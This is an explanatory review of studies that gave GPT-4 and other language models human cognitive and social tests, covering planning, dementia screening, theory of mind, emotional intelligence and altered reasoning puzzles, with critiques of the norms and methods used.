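GPT-4 scored in the normal range on a test of absurd statements, such as one that describes bright sunshine outside a farm and rain inside it. GPT-3.5 scored 6 out of 14, and only 2 when the researchers used a prompt that encouraged written steps. GPT-4 was also in the normal range at explaining characters' behaviour in 13 stories, while GPT-3.5 got 9 right, below the cut-off of 12. The stories belong to a social battery that also covers emotions, manners and moral judgement, and GPT-4 scored in the normal range on every part.

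In the test of forbidden endings, the model has to finish a sentence with a word that makes no sense there. For example, an Italian equivalent of "when you go to bed, turn off the..." should not end in "light". GPT-4 never gave the obvious word, but it gave a loosely related one five to seven times (the article gives this range for three models together). Its score fell between the 5th and 25th percentiles, the low end of normal.

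Clinicians use these tests to detect impairment, and most healthy people do well on them. Healthy older people, for example, get 16 to 20 of the 20 pronoun questions right. GPT-4 got 19, so we can tell that it had no obvious difficulty but not how good it was.

The linking-word test is hard enough that people's scores vary widely, and GPT-4 scored at the 52nd percentile. But the norm group had 15 seconds per item, and the researchers didn't time the models. They also tested GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website and didn't report a snapshot, so the exact version is unknown.

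### The Tower of London in words

GPT-4 failed only on planning, where it did badly. In the Tower of London test, a person moves coloured beads between three pegs to match a picture, under rules that limit the moves. Most of the chatbots in the study couldn't take images, so Loconte and colleagues wrote a text version. The prompt gave the rules and the starting position, worked through one example step by step, and then described a new goal. The model had to list the moves that would reach it.

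GPT-4 had three attempts at each of 12 problems. An attempt ended when the model reached the goal, broke a rule or finished with the wrong arrangement. If it broke a rule, the researchers told it what it had done wrong. Each problem was worth 3 points if solved on the first attempt, 2 on the second, 1 on the third and 0 if unsolved, for a maximum of 36. GPT-4 scored 8, so it solved between three and eight problems. Its score is below the 1st percentile for the Italian norm group.

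Illegal moves were the main cause of failure in all four models. Loconte and colleagues think the models lacked a way to monitor their own moves. They cite Webb and colleagues, who built a planning system from six language-model modules. When Webb's group removed the module that checks moves against the rules, the system proposed more illegal moves.

Another possible explanation is that the text version is a harder test. A person who moves a bead can see the new arrangement on the pegs. A model working in text has to work out the new arrangement itself after every move, and one mistake makes the rest of the plan useless. GPT-3.5 often misdescribed the position it had reached.

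The researchers partly anticipated this objection. They described an arrangement of balls in words and asked five questions about it, such as what was above the green ball. GPT-4 got all five right, so they argue that it could handle spatial information but couldn't plan. But that check used one fixed arrangement, while in the Tower of London the arrangement changes with every move.

I'd need the scores of people who took the version described in words, without beads or paper, to know how much of GPT-4's deficit is due to poor planning.

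 The norm group had the beads in front of them throughout.

### A dementia screen for chatbots

The best-known of these studies, and the least serious in tone, is *Age against the machine*, which the BMJ, a medical journal, published in December 2024. In it, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short test that doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. The maximum score is 30, and doctors usually treat 26 or more as normal.

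| Part of the test | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing and connecting (5) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Naming animals (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attention (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Language (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Abstraction (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recalling five words later (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Time and place (6) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
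| Total (30) | 25 | 26 | 25 | 16 | 22 |

The researchers typed the instructions instead of speaking them. In one attention task, a patient taps whenever the examiner says the letter A. The chatbots instead read the letters and printed an asterisk or the word "tap". The text format removed some of the difficulty, as it did with Digit Span. The delayed recall task was also easier because the five words stayed in the conversation.

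The drawing tasks were harder to convert. A patient copies a cube, draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and draws a line that joins numbers and letters in alternating order. The chatbots could produce a picture or use ASCII art (drawings made of keyboard characters), and the researchers sometimes had to tell them to do so.

No model completed the joining task. Claude described the right answer in words but got no point because it couldn't draw it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced elaborate, shaded cubes that didn't match the original. In 2024 ChatGPT normally made pictures by sending a written description to DALL-E 3, a separate image generator, so those drawings may reflect DALL-E's abilities as much as GPT-4's.

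### The "impairment" and "ageing" readings

GPT-4's score indicated mild cognitive impairment by the usual cut-off, while GPT-4o's did not. GPT-4o scored one point higher because it copied the cube, which it did only after the researchers explicitly told it to use ASCII art.

GPT-4 lost three of its five missing points on drawing and the other two on place. It gave the date correctly but couldn't say where it was. Dayan and colleagues joke that this is a confabulation, because the models run on servers in real buildings. But a chatbot normally has no information about which building it is running in, whereas a patient who doesn't know the city has lost knowledge that most people have. Giving GPT-4 those two points, on the grounds that the question doesn't apply, would raise its total to 27 and remove the diagnosis. The researchers had made a similar allowance in earlier rounds, when they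 gave models without vision a version of the test for blind patients.

Even in people, a score below 26 is a reason to investigate further. *Post-COVID-19 Cognitive Dysfunction* gives average scores of 22.1 for people with mild cognitive impairment and 16.2 for people with Alzheimer's disease. Gemini 1.0's score of 16 is close to the Alzheimer's average, but this doesn't mean it has the same problem. Gemini 1.5, which also scored zero for recall, produced most or all of the words after a hint, so the information was still available to it.

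The claim about ageing is weaker still. Dayan and colleagues found that "older" chatbots, meaning those released earlier, scored lower. GPT-4 scored one point below GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.0 scored six points below Gemini 1.5. These comparisons between different models show that each company's later model did better on this test. Showing decline would require testing the same model twice and finding that its score had dropped.

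The article appeared in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which traditionally includes playful research, and says its terms about ageing and disease are only metaphors. BMJ Group's press release, *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, didn't mention the metaphor, although it noted that the researchers acknowledge essential differences between brains and language models. The linguistics blog Language Log, in a post also called *Age against the machine*, noted that several news outlets reported the study as if it were entirely serious. A commenter there raised the central objection that impairment is a state while decline is a process, and that the earlier chatbots were worse from the start.

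A developer's update can improve some of a model's skills and damage others, but models don't get worse through age. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes a study that compared GPT-4 with an earlier version of itself, which is the right way to test whether a model has got worse. Some users took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become less useful, though it had improved slightly on a visual reasoning problem. James Zou of Stanford University thought it was an oversimplification to say that ChatGPT was getting "dumber".

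Training on bad data can also harm a model. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at three American universities kept training language models on short, viral social media posts, and the models got worse at reasoning and at handling long texts. The new training data caused the decline in that experiment, and the researchers could compare the models before and after the training.

The BMJ study supports only the modest finding that in 2024 these chatbots handled most of the verbal tasks well and did badly on drawing and spatial tasks. This agrees with the Wechsler results.

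### Who is in the norm group

A test score that looks low can be normal for people. GPT-4 found the linking word in 49 of 122 items, which is an ordinary score by the Italian norms, though 40% would be a poor result on most exams. Its score of 8 out of 36 on the Tower of London is far outside the normal range, so the test's difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

But a model's result can depend on the comparison group. Loconte and colleagues found GPT-3.5 impaired at spotting absurd statements compared with people aged 31 to 45 who had more than 15 years of education. Compared with people aged 61 to 75 who had three to seven years of schooling, the same answers were in the normal range. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot could replace an educated professional has a reason to choose the younger, better-educated group, and should state that reason.

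A fixed cut-off makes this choice easy to miss. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* reports that only 52.5% of a group of cognitively healthy people from ethnic minorities in the UK reached the MoCA's threshold, while 96.5% and 98% of them passed two other screening tests. Age, education and command of English all affected the results. If the MoCA can misclassify nearly half of a group of healthy people, GPT-4's one-point shortfall is very weak evidence of impairment.

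Norms also apply only if the new test-taker does the same task as the people in the sample. GPT-4's vocabulary and general knowledge tests come closest to meeting that condition, because typing a definition is similar to saying one. Digit Span is much further from meeting it, because the digits stay in GPT-4's prompt while people hear them and have to remember them. A researcher could measure the effect of this difference fairly cheaply by giving Digit Span to a group of 25-year-olds with the digits printed in front of them, and then comparing GPT-4 with that group.

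## GPT-4 against human volunteers on social and emotional tests

Many social tests consist of short written stories with questions, so volunteers and GPT-4 can read the same text. Most of these tests measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. The largest study described here recruited its own volunteers. Two others compared GPT-4 with averages from people tested years earlier, which makes their results harder to interpret.

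### A false-belief story and its control

In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, reads the label and doesn't look inside. If someone asks what Sam thinks is in the bag, the right answer is chocolate. To reach that answer by reasoning, a reader has to keep Sam's belief separate from what the bag actually contains.

A shortcut, such as always repeating the label or assuming that the character is wrong, would also give the right answer. Researchers can detect this with a control condition, a matched version of the task in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one control, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before reading the label, so Sam's belief is true and the right answer is popcorn.

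The story comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), which PNAS published in its final form in 2024. It used 40 tasks written for the study. Half involved misleading containers, and half involved a change that happens while a character is away, such as someone moving a cat to a different box. Each task had eight versions: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a reversed copy of all four (for example, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label). After each version, the model completed two sentences, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A task counted as solved only if all 16 completions were right.

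The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks: 90% of those with containers and 60% of the others. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 20%. This all-or-nothing scoring can make a small difference between models look large. If a model gets each completion right with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, then

probability of solving a task = q¹⁶

With *q* = 0.98 the model would solve 72% of the tasks, and with *q* = 0.90 only 19%. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may therefore have been much closer on single sentences than their scores suggest. (Real errors probably cluster in particular stories, so this is only a rough guide.)

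Kosinski puts GPT-4 level with six-year-olds, based on a review of 178 studies of children. This comparison is loose at best, because children in such studies don't usually have to pass as many controls as GPT-4 did, which makes a score of 75% harder for GPT-4 to achieve than for a child.

### Ullman's altered stories

Kosinski posted the first version of the study in February 2023, before GPT-4's release and without the true-belief controls. The best model at that point, a version of GPT-3.5, did well. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then took two of the stories and wrote four altered versions of each.

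In the altered popcorn stories, the bag is transparent, Sam can't read, a trusted friend has told Sam to ignore the label, or Sam filled the bag and wrote the label. In each version, Sam has no good reason to expect chocolate. The model still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at probabilities between 87% and 98%. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had just taken the cat out.

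Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. By analogy, someone who answers a hundred small multiplication problems correctly but gets 213 × 261 completely wrong has probably memorised the answers. Kosinski replies that eight hand-picked failures on two tasks can't show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. Both arguments seem partly right. The altered stories show that GPT-3.5 had not learned a general method, but they don't show how many tasks it would fail.

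Ullman also didn't test GPT-4, so his results aren't direct evidence about it. Kosinski's final version did test GPT-4 on a control much like the trusted-friend story. When a cousin phoned Sam to explain what the bag contained, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. When Sam had looked inside the bag, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" in 88.5% of 1,000 completions and "chocolate" in the rest.

Ullman assumed that people would find the alterations trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 757 volunteers in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The GPT models did poorly on the altered stories, as Ullman would have predicted, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the models still did significantly worse than people. The alterations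 therefore distinguish people from GPT-4, but less clearly than they first seemed to.

The human results also matter for a later objection. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang et al., 2025), a letter responding to Kosinski, suggests that developers may have trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks. It would treat it as a sign of such training if a model attributed a false belief to someone who could see inside a transparent container. That test would only work if people rarely made the same mistake. The letter's other proposal, to use tasks with a radically different structure from any in the published literature, looks more promising.

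### Five tests on the same text

For their main study, Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. They ran GPT-4 in April 2023 through the ChatGPT website, in 15 separate chats per test. They recruited 250 people online, about 50 for each test, who read the same items and typed their answers. Two follow-up experiments, including the one on altered stories, brought the total number of human participants to 1,907.

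| Test | What the test-taker does | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predicts where a character will look for a moved object | Level with people | Level | Level |
| Irony | Decides whether a speaker means a remark literally | Above | Below | Below |
| Hinting | Works out what an indirect remark is asking for | Above | Level | Below |
| Strange stories | Explains why a character says something untrue | Above | Level | Below |
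| Faux pas | Decides whether a speaker knew that a remark was out of place | Below | Far below | Above |

"Level" on false belief means nearly everyone got full marks, so that test couldn't rank anyone. In the other rows, it means the researchers found no significant difference.

GPT-4 outscored people on three tests, but the evidence for its lead is stronger on strange stories than on irony and hinting. The probability of seeing such a difference by chance was about one in 100,000 on strange stories and 4% on irony and hinting, just under the usual 5% threshold. These calculations treat 15 chats with one model as if they were 15 separate test-takers.

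The researchers also tried to find out whether the models were repeating published answers. Every test except irony was publicly available, so they wrote novel items for the other four, keeping the logic of the published items but changing the names, objects and events. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the new ones. GPT-4 showed no significant drop on any test. This is fairly good evidence for hinting and strange stories, where the test-taker has to write an explanation. It's weaker for false belief and faux pas, as Strachan and colleagues acknowledge, because those stories follow a fixed pattern that a model could learn without memorising any particular item. (Other researchers later reused this set of items to compare 54 models.)

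### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Strachan and colleagues scored only the last question, to which the expected answer is no.

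GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew, it tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. Nearly all the errors were refusals to choose, and only two of 349 responses from the GPT models stated that the speaker did know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. It might identify the right explanation for the remark but rate it no higher than the alternatives. Or it might rate the right explanation as most likely but still not endorse it. To test these, they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, instead of simply whether the speaker knew. GPT-4 then got every item right. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it still missed the faux pas in about 9% of items.

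As with GPT-4's 100% on HANS, the perfect score could have come from always giving the same answer, because every story in this version of the test contained a faux pas. The full test has ten control stories without a faux pas, according to *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), but this study didn't use them.

The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion, he meets Amanda, a former classmate.

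- In the faux pas version, Amanda describes an awkward boy from school who wrote poetry and hopes that he isn't there.
- In the neutral version, Amanda asks where the bar is.
- In the version that implies knowledge, Amanda asks whether Michael still writes poetry.

A test-taker who follows the story should choose "didn't know" most often for the faux pas version and "knew" most often for the version that implies knowledge. A new group of 900 people showed this pattern, as did GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, but it didn't distinguish the neutral version from the one that implied knowledge. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, even when Amanda had only asked for directions to the bar. Its near-perfect score on the original test, which was higher than people's, therefore probably came largely from a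 bias towards assuming ignorance and offence.

### Ability and willingness to commit

Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. The new stories support this, because GPT-4 often declined to choose even when the question asked only what was more likely:

| Version | People who were unsure | GPT-4 responses that were unsure |
|---|---|---|
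| Faux pas | 4% | 7% |
| Neutral | 9% | 47% |
| Knowledge implied | 0% | 19% |

GPT-4's answer is hard to call wrong in the neutral version, since a question about the bar doesn't show what Amanda remembers. Its hesitation is stranger in the last version, where none of the 298 human responses was unsure.

The same doubt applies to the original faux pas question. The story never states whether Lisa knew about the curtains, so GPT-4's answer was literally correct. People assume that a friend wouldn't knowingly insult someone's new curtains, and they score higher because of it. GPT-4's low score therefore reflects a difference in how much evidence it required before answering at least as much as a difference in social understanding.

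The source of this caution is less certain. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against made-up facts taught GPT-4 to avoid claims without full evidence. That would fit GPT-4's good hinting score, because a model can offer an interpretation in its own words on the hinting test without ruling out others. But they didn't test a version of GPT-4 without that training, which would have checked this directly.

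The difference between what GPT-4 can infer and how it answers may not matter much to its users. If a chatbot can work out that a remark was an accident but answers that it can't be sure, the user still gets the less helpful answer. Researchers should count the inference if they want to measure what the model can do, and the first answer if they want to measure what it usually does.

### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

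Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in models comes from two meanings of the term. Suppose someone sees an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* by some mental process *f*, so that *M* = *f*(*A*). A model given the same action produces *M*′ by its own process, *f*′. Theory of mind in the model can mean that the answers match (*M* = *M*′) or that the processes match (*f* = *f*′).

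Two systems can give the same answers through different processes. Hu and colleagues describe a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Whenever it fails, someone adds the missing answer, and its score rises although it has learned nothing about multiplication. They worry that companies might improve closed models similarly, by training them on failures that researchers have published.

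Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly show that the models' answers match people's. Studies that deny it mostly use altered stories to argue that models reach their answers by a different process than people do, so Kosinski and Ullman could both be right. Hu and colleagues want researchers to focus on the process, which makes sense if the goal is to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar situations. But psychologists still disagree about which process people use.

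Altered stories can also mislead in the other direction, because they often add an auxiliary demand, something the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. The transparent bag, for instance, requires some physical reasoning. The wording can add difficulty too. Hu and colleagues quote a story from another test set in which a hard drive holds audio files "yet, confusingly," is labeled as holding video. A reader may take "confusingly" as a hint that a character will be confused, even though an engineer's boss then explains what the drive contains.

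Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state such demands, add controls for them, and measure how people do instead of assuming they will score 100%. Strachan and colleagues did well by that standard, since testing volunteers showed that half of the supposedly trivial alterations weren't trivial. Hu and colleagues also recommend using models that stay fixed and, ideally, are open, but GPT-4 on the ChatGPT website was neither fixed nor open.

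### Emotional intelligence tests

Outscoring people doesn't always mean much unless the human group is well matched. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five multiple-choice tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The expected answer is presumably relief.

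Each model took every test ten times. The six models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The model the researchers call "ChatGPT-4" averaged 79%. They don't say which version they tested, and ChatGPT offered both GPT-4 and GPT-4o at the time.

The same article contains a second set of human scores. Its authors also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of the tests, and they recruited 467 people online to take both the old and the new versions. Those people's scores on the old tests give a more recent comparison:

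| Test | ChatGPT-4 | People in the original studies | People in the newer online groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an effective response to an emotional situation | 75% | 52% | 69% (short form) |
| Naming the emotion that a situation causes | 72% | 60% | 63% (short form) |
| Naming two emotions in a longer story | 80% | 67% | 68% |
| Choosing helpful thoughts about one's own feelings at work | 87% | 56% | 54% |
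| Choosing how to respond to another person's feelings at work | 82% | 45% | 54% |
| Average | 79% | 56% | 62% |

ChatGPT-4's average lead shrinks from 23 points to 17 when it is compared with the newer groups. On the first test, the lead shrinks from 23 points to 6, although the short form may simply be easier. Most of the original participants were university students, including the 112 Australian undergraduates who took the first test. The newer participants were in their late thirties on average.

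Comparisons with old samples have problems besides mismatched ages. Researchers can't give the two groups identical instructions, check how hard the earlier participants tried, or add a control after an odd result, as Strachan and colleagues did with faux pas. ChatGPT-4 still beat both groups on all five tests, so the choice of sample mainly affects the size of its lead.

The lead is hard to interpret because the test developers mostly took the correct answers from psychological theories or from experts, and a model trained on a great deal of psychology writing may know those theories better than a typical volunteer does. The two workplace tests also ask people what they themselves would think or do, so volunteers lose points for admitting to habits, such as blaming the boss, that a chatbot doesn't have. ChatGPT-4's leads over the original samples are largest on these two tests, at 31 and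 37 points.

There is some evidence that people and models found the same questions hard. Across 105 items, the share of people who answered correctly correlated moderately with the share of correct model answers (*r* = 0.46). Models may still reach their answers very differently from people.

The tests ChatGPT-4 wrote were about as difficult as the originals overall, with average scores of 63% and 62%, but individual tests were much easier or harder than their originals. People scored 93% on its version of the first test, compared with 69% on the original, and 47% on its version of the two-emotion test, compared with 68%. ChatGPT-4 could write believable emotional situations, but it couldn't reliably control how difficult they were.

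### Later theory-of-mind results

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this research relies mainly on false-belief stories and GPT models. This focus matters because the test format may help models most on false-belief questions. On *ToMBench* (2024), which covers a broader set of social questions, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 75.3% overall and people scored 85.4%, but the model scored higher than people on the false-belief questions.

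One possible reason, according to Strachan and colleagues, is that people have to hold back what they know about an object's real location to predict where a character will look, while a model may have no point of view of its own to hold back. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests something close to this, using a task in which the reader estimates how likely a character is to look in each of several containers. In an earlier study, adults who knew where the object really was rated that container as a likelier place for the character to look. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no such bias, and gave the container that matched the character's belief a probability of about 100%. GPT-4o was inconsistent, giving the container that matched the character's belief 43% without information about the real location and about 77% with it, the reverse of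 the human pattern.

GPT-4 also did well on stories with nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes a third knows. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote new questions of this kind and recruited a new group of adults to answer them. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and beat them on questions with six levels. As with Digit Span, having the text in its context window may have helped GPT-4.

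Newer models get nearly everything right on some of the older tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), models trained to write out their reasoning scored close to 100% on the strange stories, with a few errors on sarcasm and on double bluffs, where a character tells the truth and expects others to disbelieve it. Scores were lower in *OmniToM* (2026), which requires models to spell out characters' beliefs. GPT-5 scored about 87 out of 100 at identifying what type of content a belief had in false-belief stories, and 73 in stories about persuasion.

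Other researchers have replaced questions about beliefs with tasks that require a model to act on them. In the simulated social scenes of *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, often chose unsuitable actions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), people and models had to plan and carry out actions that would give someone else a particular belief. When that belief was false, GPT-5 succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate wasn't significantly different from people's, while those of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about 20 points lower. Claude 3 Haiku, released in the same spring as GPT-4o, almost never succeeded.

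## Experiments that alter reasoning and memory tasks

A model that has learned how to solve a kind of problem should still solve it when the details change. Much as Ullman did with the popcorn stories, researchers testing GPT-4 on reasoning and memory kept a task's logic, changed something else and checked whether accuracy held. Some changed only surface details, such as the objects and numbers in a well-known puzzle, which exposes a model that has memorised the published answer. Others changed a rule the puzzle relies on, such as the order of the alphabet, which also exposes a model that has memorised a procedure for the usual version.

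An altered task may simply be harder, so people need to take both versions too. The useful figure is how much further the model falls than people do:

extra drop = (model's original score − model's altered score) − (people's original score − people's altered score)

If altering a task lowers the model's score much more than people's, something in the alteration hurts the model's performance more. The larger drop doesn't identify the cause, which is the subject of most of the arguments below.

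### Trick questions with new numbers

The cognitive reflection test consists of short math problems that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, used 150 new items modelled on the test's three original questions. In one item, which appears in their preprint *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022, later revised), a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting answer is that the camera costs 40 cents, but it costs 20 cents and the potato costs $1.20.

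They also used 50 "semantic illusions", which are questions with a false premise, such as where whales have their gills. For comparison, 455 people each answered four items.

| | Sums: correct | Sums: tempting wrong answer | Illusions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (last version) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| GPT-4 in ChatGPT | 96% | 0% | 88% |

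GPT-4 wrote out its steps in about 85% of its answers to the sums. To test whether it needed them, the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer without explaining. It stopped writing steps, its share of correct answers fell from 95% to 88%, and its share of tempting wrong answers rose from 0% to 10%. (The paper gives GPT-4's starting score as both 95% and 96%.) GPT-3.5's score didn't change significantly. Written steps therefore helped GPT-4 a little, but it could solve most of the sums without them.

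Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to a well-developed intuition, which in people can come from practice on similar problems. Their results suggest that a model might need little practice. GPT-3's accuracy on one type of sum rose from 2% to 92% when they put two solved examples before each question, and on another type from 12% to 92% with seven. Each type has a fixed recipe. For the potato and the camera, the recipe is to subtract the price difference from the total and halve the result. New objects and numbers rule out a memorised answer, but a model that had learned the recipe in training would still get all 50 versions right. In the preprint, the researchers say ChatGPT's training data probably included enough similar sums for it to learn the recipes. They think this explanation is less likely for the illusions, which have no common recipe.

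In an earlier preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" from the sums, and GPT-3 got every item right. This doesn't necessarily show better reasoning, because plain subtraction gives the right answer when the potato costs $1 rather than $1 more than the camera. GPT-3 may well have been subtracting in both versions.

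GPT-4 would have needed a similar test in reverse, with questions that look like tricks but aren't. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested newer models this way, using riddles and versions of them with the trick removed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 91% of the riddles correctly but only 44% of the versions without a trick, and GPT-4.1 scored 94% and 47%. In 68% of its answers to the questions without a trick, GPT-5.4 reasoned as though there were one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that largely avoided this. Because the test used riddles rather than arithmetic problems, the results don't prove that GPT-4 was following a set procedure in 2023, but they do show that a high score on trick questions can come partly from expecting a trick.

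Models often make different mistakes than people do. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested seven models on classic reasoning problems and found that most wrong answers didn't match a known human bias. Even GPT-3.5, which showed such biases most often, did so in only 22% of its responses.

### The same analogy in two alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees that a b c d has become a b c e and has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. Harder versions add complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed string, so the solver has to work out what "the same way" means.

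Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string analogy problems to 57 students and to GPT-3, which did better than the students' average. They ran only preliminary tests on GPT-4. Hodel and West (2023), in their *Response*, gave GPT-3 problems with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did much worse on most types of problem, while people still did well.

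One of these shuffled alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends o p d i c s e. The table shows an analogy in this alphabet next to one that uses the same positions in the standard alphabet.

| | Standard alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | f g h i → f g h j | b f z t → b f z n |
| Question | u v w x → ? | p d i c → ? |
| Answer | u v w y | p d i s |

In both columns, the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. A solver who understands "the next letter" can apply that idea in either column, but one who has only learned common runs of letters won't know how to answer in the second.

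Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the problems to 263 people online and to three OpenAI models, including the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. (The paper once labels this snapshot "GPT-4 Turbo", a model that didn't yet exist.) These are the average scores over all the alphabets, including the standard one:

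| Complications | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 20% |

On the simplest problems, people did about as well with unfamiliar alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-4's accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. This difference faded on harder problems because both people and GPT-4 did badly on them with every alphabet.

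GPT-4 did seem to understand the alphabets. When Lewis and Mitchell asked it which letter came next, it was right every time. Asked which letter came before, it was right 97% of the time for letters affected by the reordering and every time for the others.

They also altered a number puzzle that Webb and colleagues had invented, the digit matrix. It is a three-by-three grid of digits that follow a rule, with the last cell blank. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random cell. People's accuracy went from 71.5% to 77.1%, and GPT-4's from 81.0% to 47.7%, so

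extra drop = (81.0 − 47.7) − (71.5 − 77.1) = 38.9 points

GPT-4 had outscored people on the original puzzle, so anyone who saw only that version would have wrongly ranked it above them. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either score. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, which is the answer only when the blank is at the end. This may explain GPT-4's drop.

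The evidence from story analogies is weaker. GPT-4 chose the better of two matching stories in 86% of presentations, and in 72% after Lewis and Mitchell reworded the right answer so that it no longer resembled the original story sentence by sentence. People's accuracy fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's drop was six points larger, but with only 18 stories, that difference could easily be due to chance.

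### Analogy or counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) attributed the failures to difficulty with counting in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, a reply to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's work. To solve the shuffled item, they argue, a model has to convert b f z t into positions 6, 7, 8 and 9, work out that the last becomes 10, and apply the same change to positions 21 to 24. Language models are known to be bad at counting through a list. If that is the problem, a model that can count should succeed.

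Without a tool for running computer code, the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo did significantly worse than people. With the tool, it wrote its own code to look up positions and did about as well as people. Based on the paper's list of errors, the model got 40 of 60 problems right when the letter moved one place and 30 of 60 when it moved two.

The errors partly support the counting explanation. GPT-4 Turbo failed nine out of ten times on one type of problem, which continues an alphabetic sequence with a final step of two places. In all nine failures, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step in the example. It answered correctly the one time it measured the step.

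But the two versions differed in more than the ability to count. In the version without code, the prompt told the model to give only the answer. In the version with code, the model usually wrote out its reasoning at length, and the researchers asked again whenever it declined to answer. The temperature was 0 without code and 1 with it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning, and a third version with written reasoning but no code would have shown how much.

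Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. Someone solving the shuffled item can find c in the printed alphabet and read off the s beside it, without working out that c is the 24th letter. GPT-4 answered every next-letter question correctly, so it could do this too. This reply seems good for problems where the letter moves one place, but weaker where it moves two, because those require a little counting. The moved blank in the digit matrices is also hard for Webb and colleagues to explain, since the solver doesn't have to find positions in a long list.

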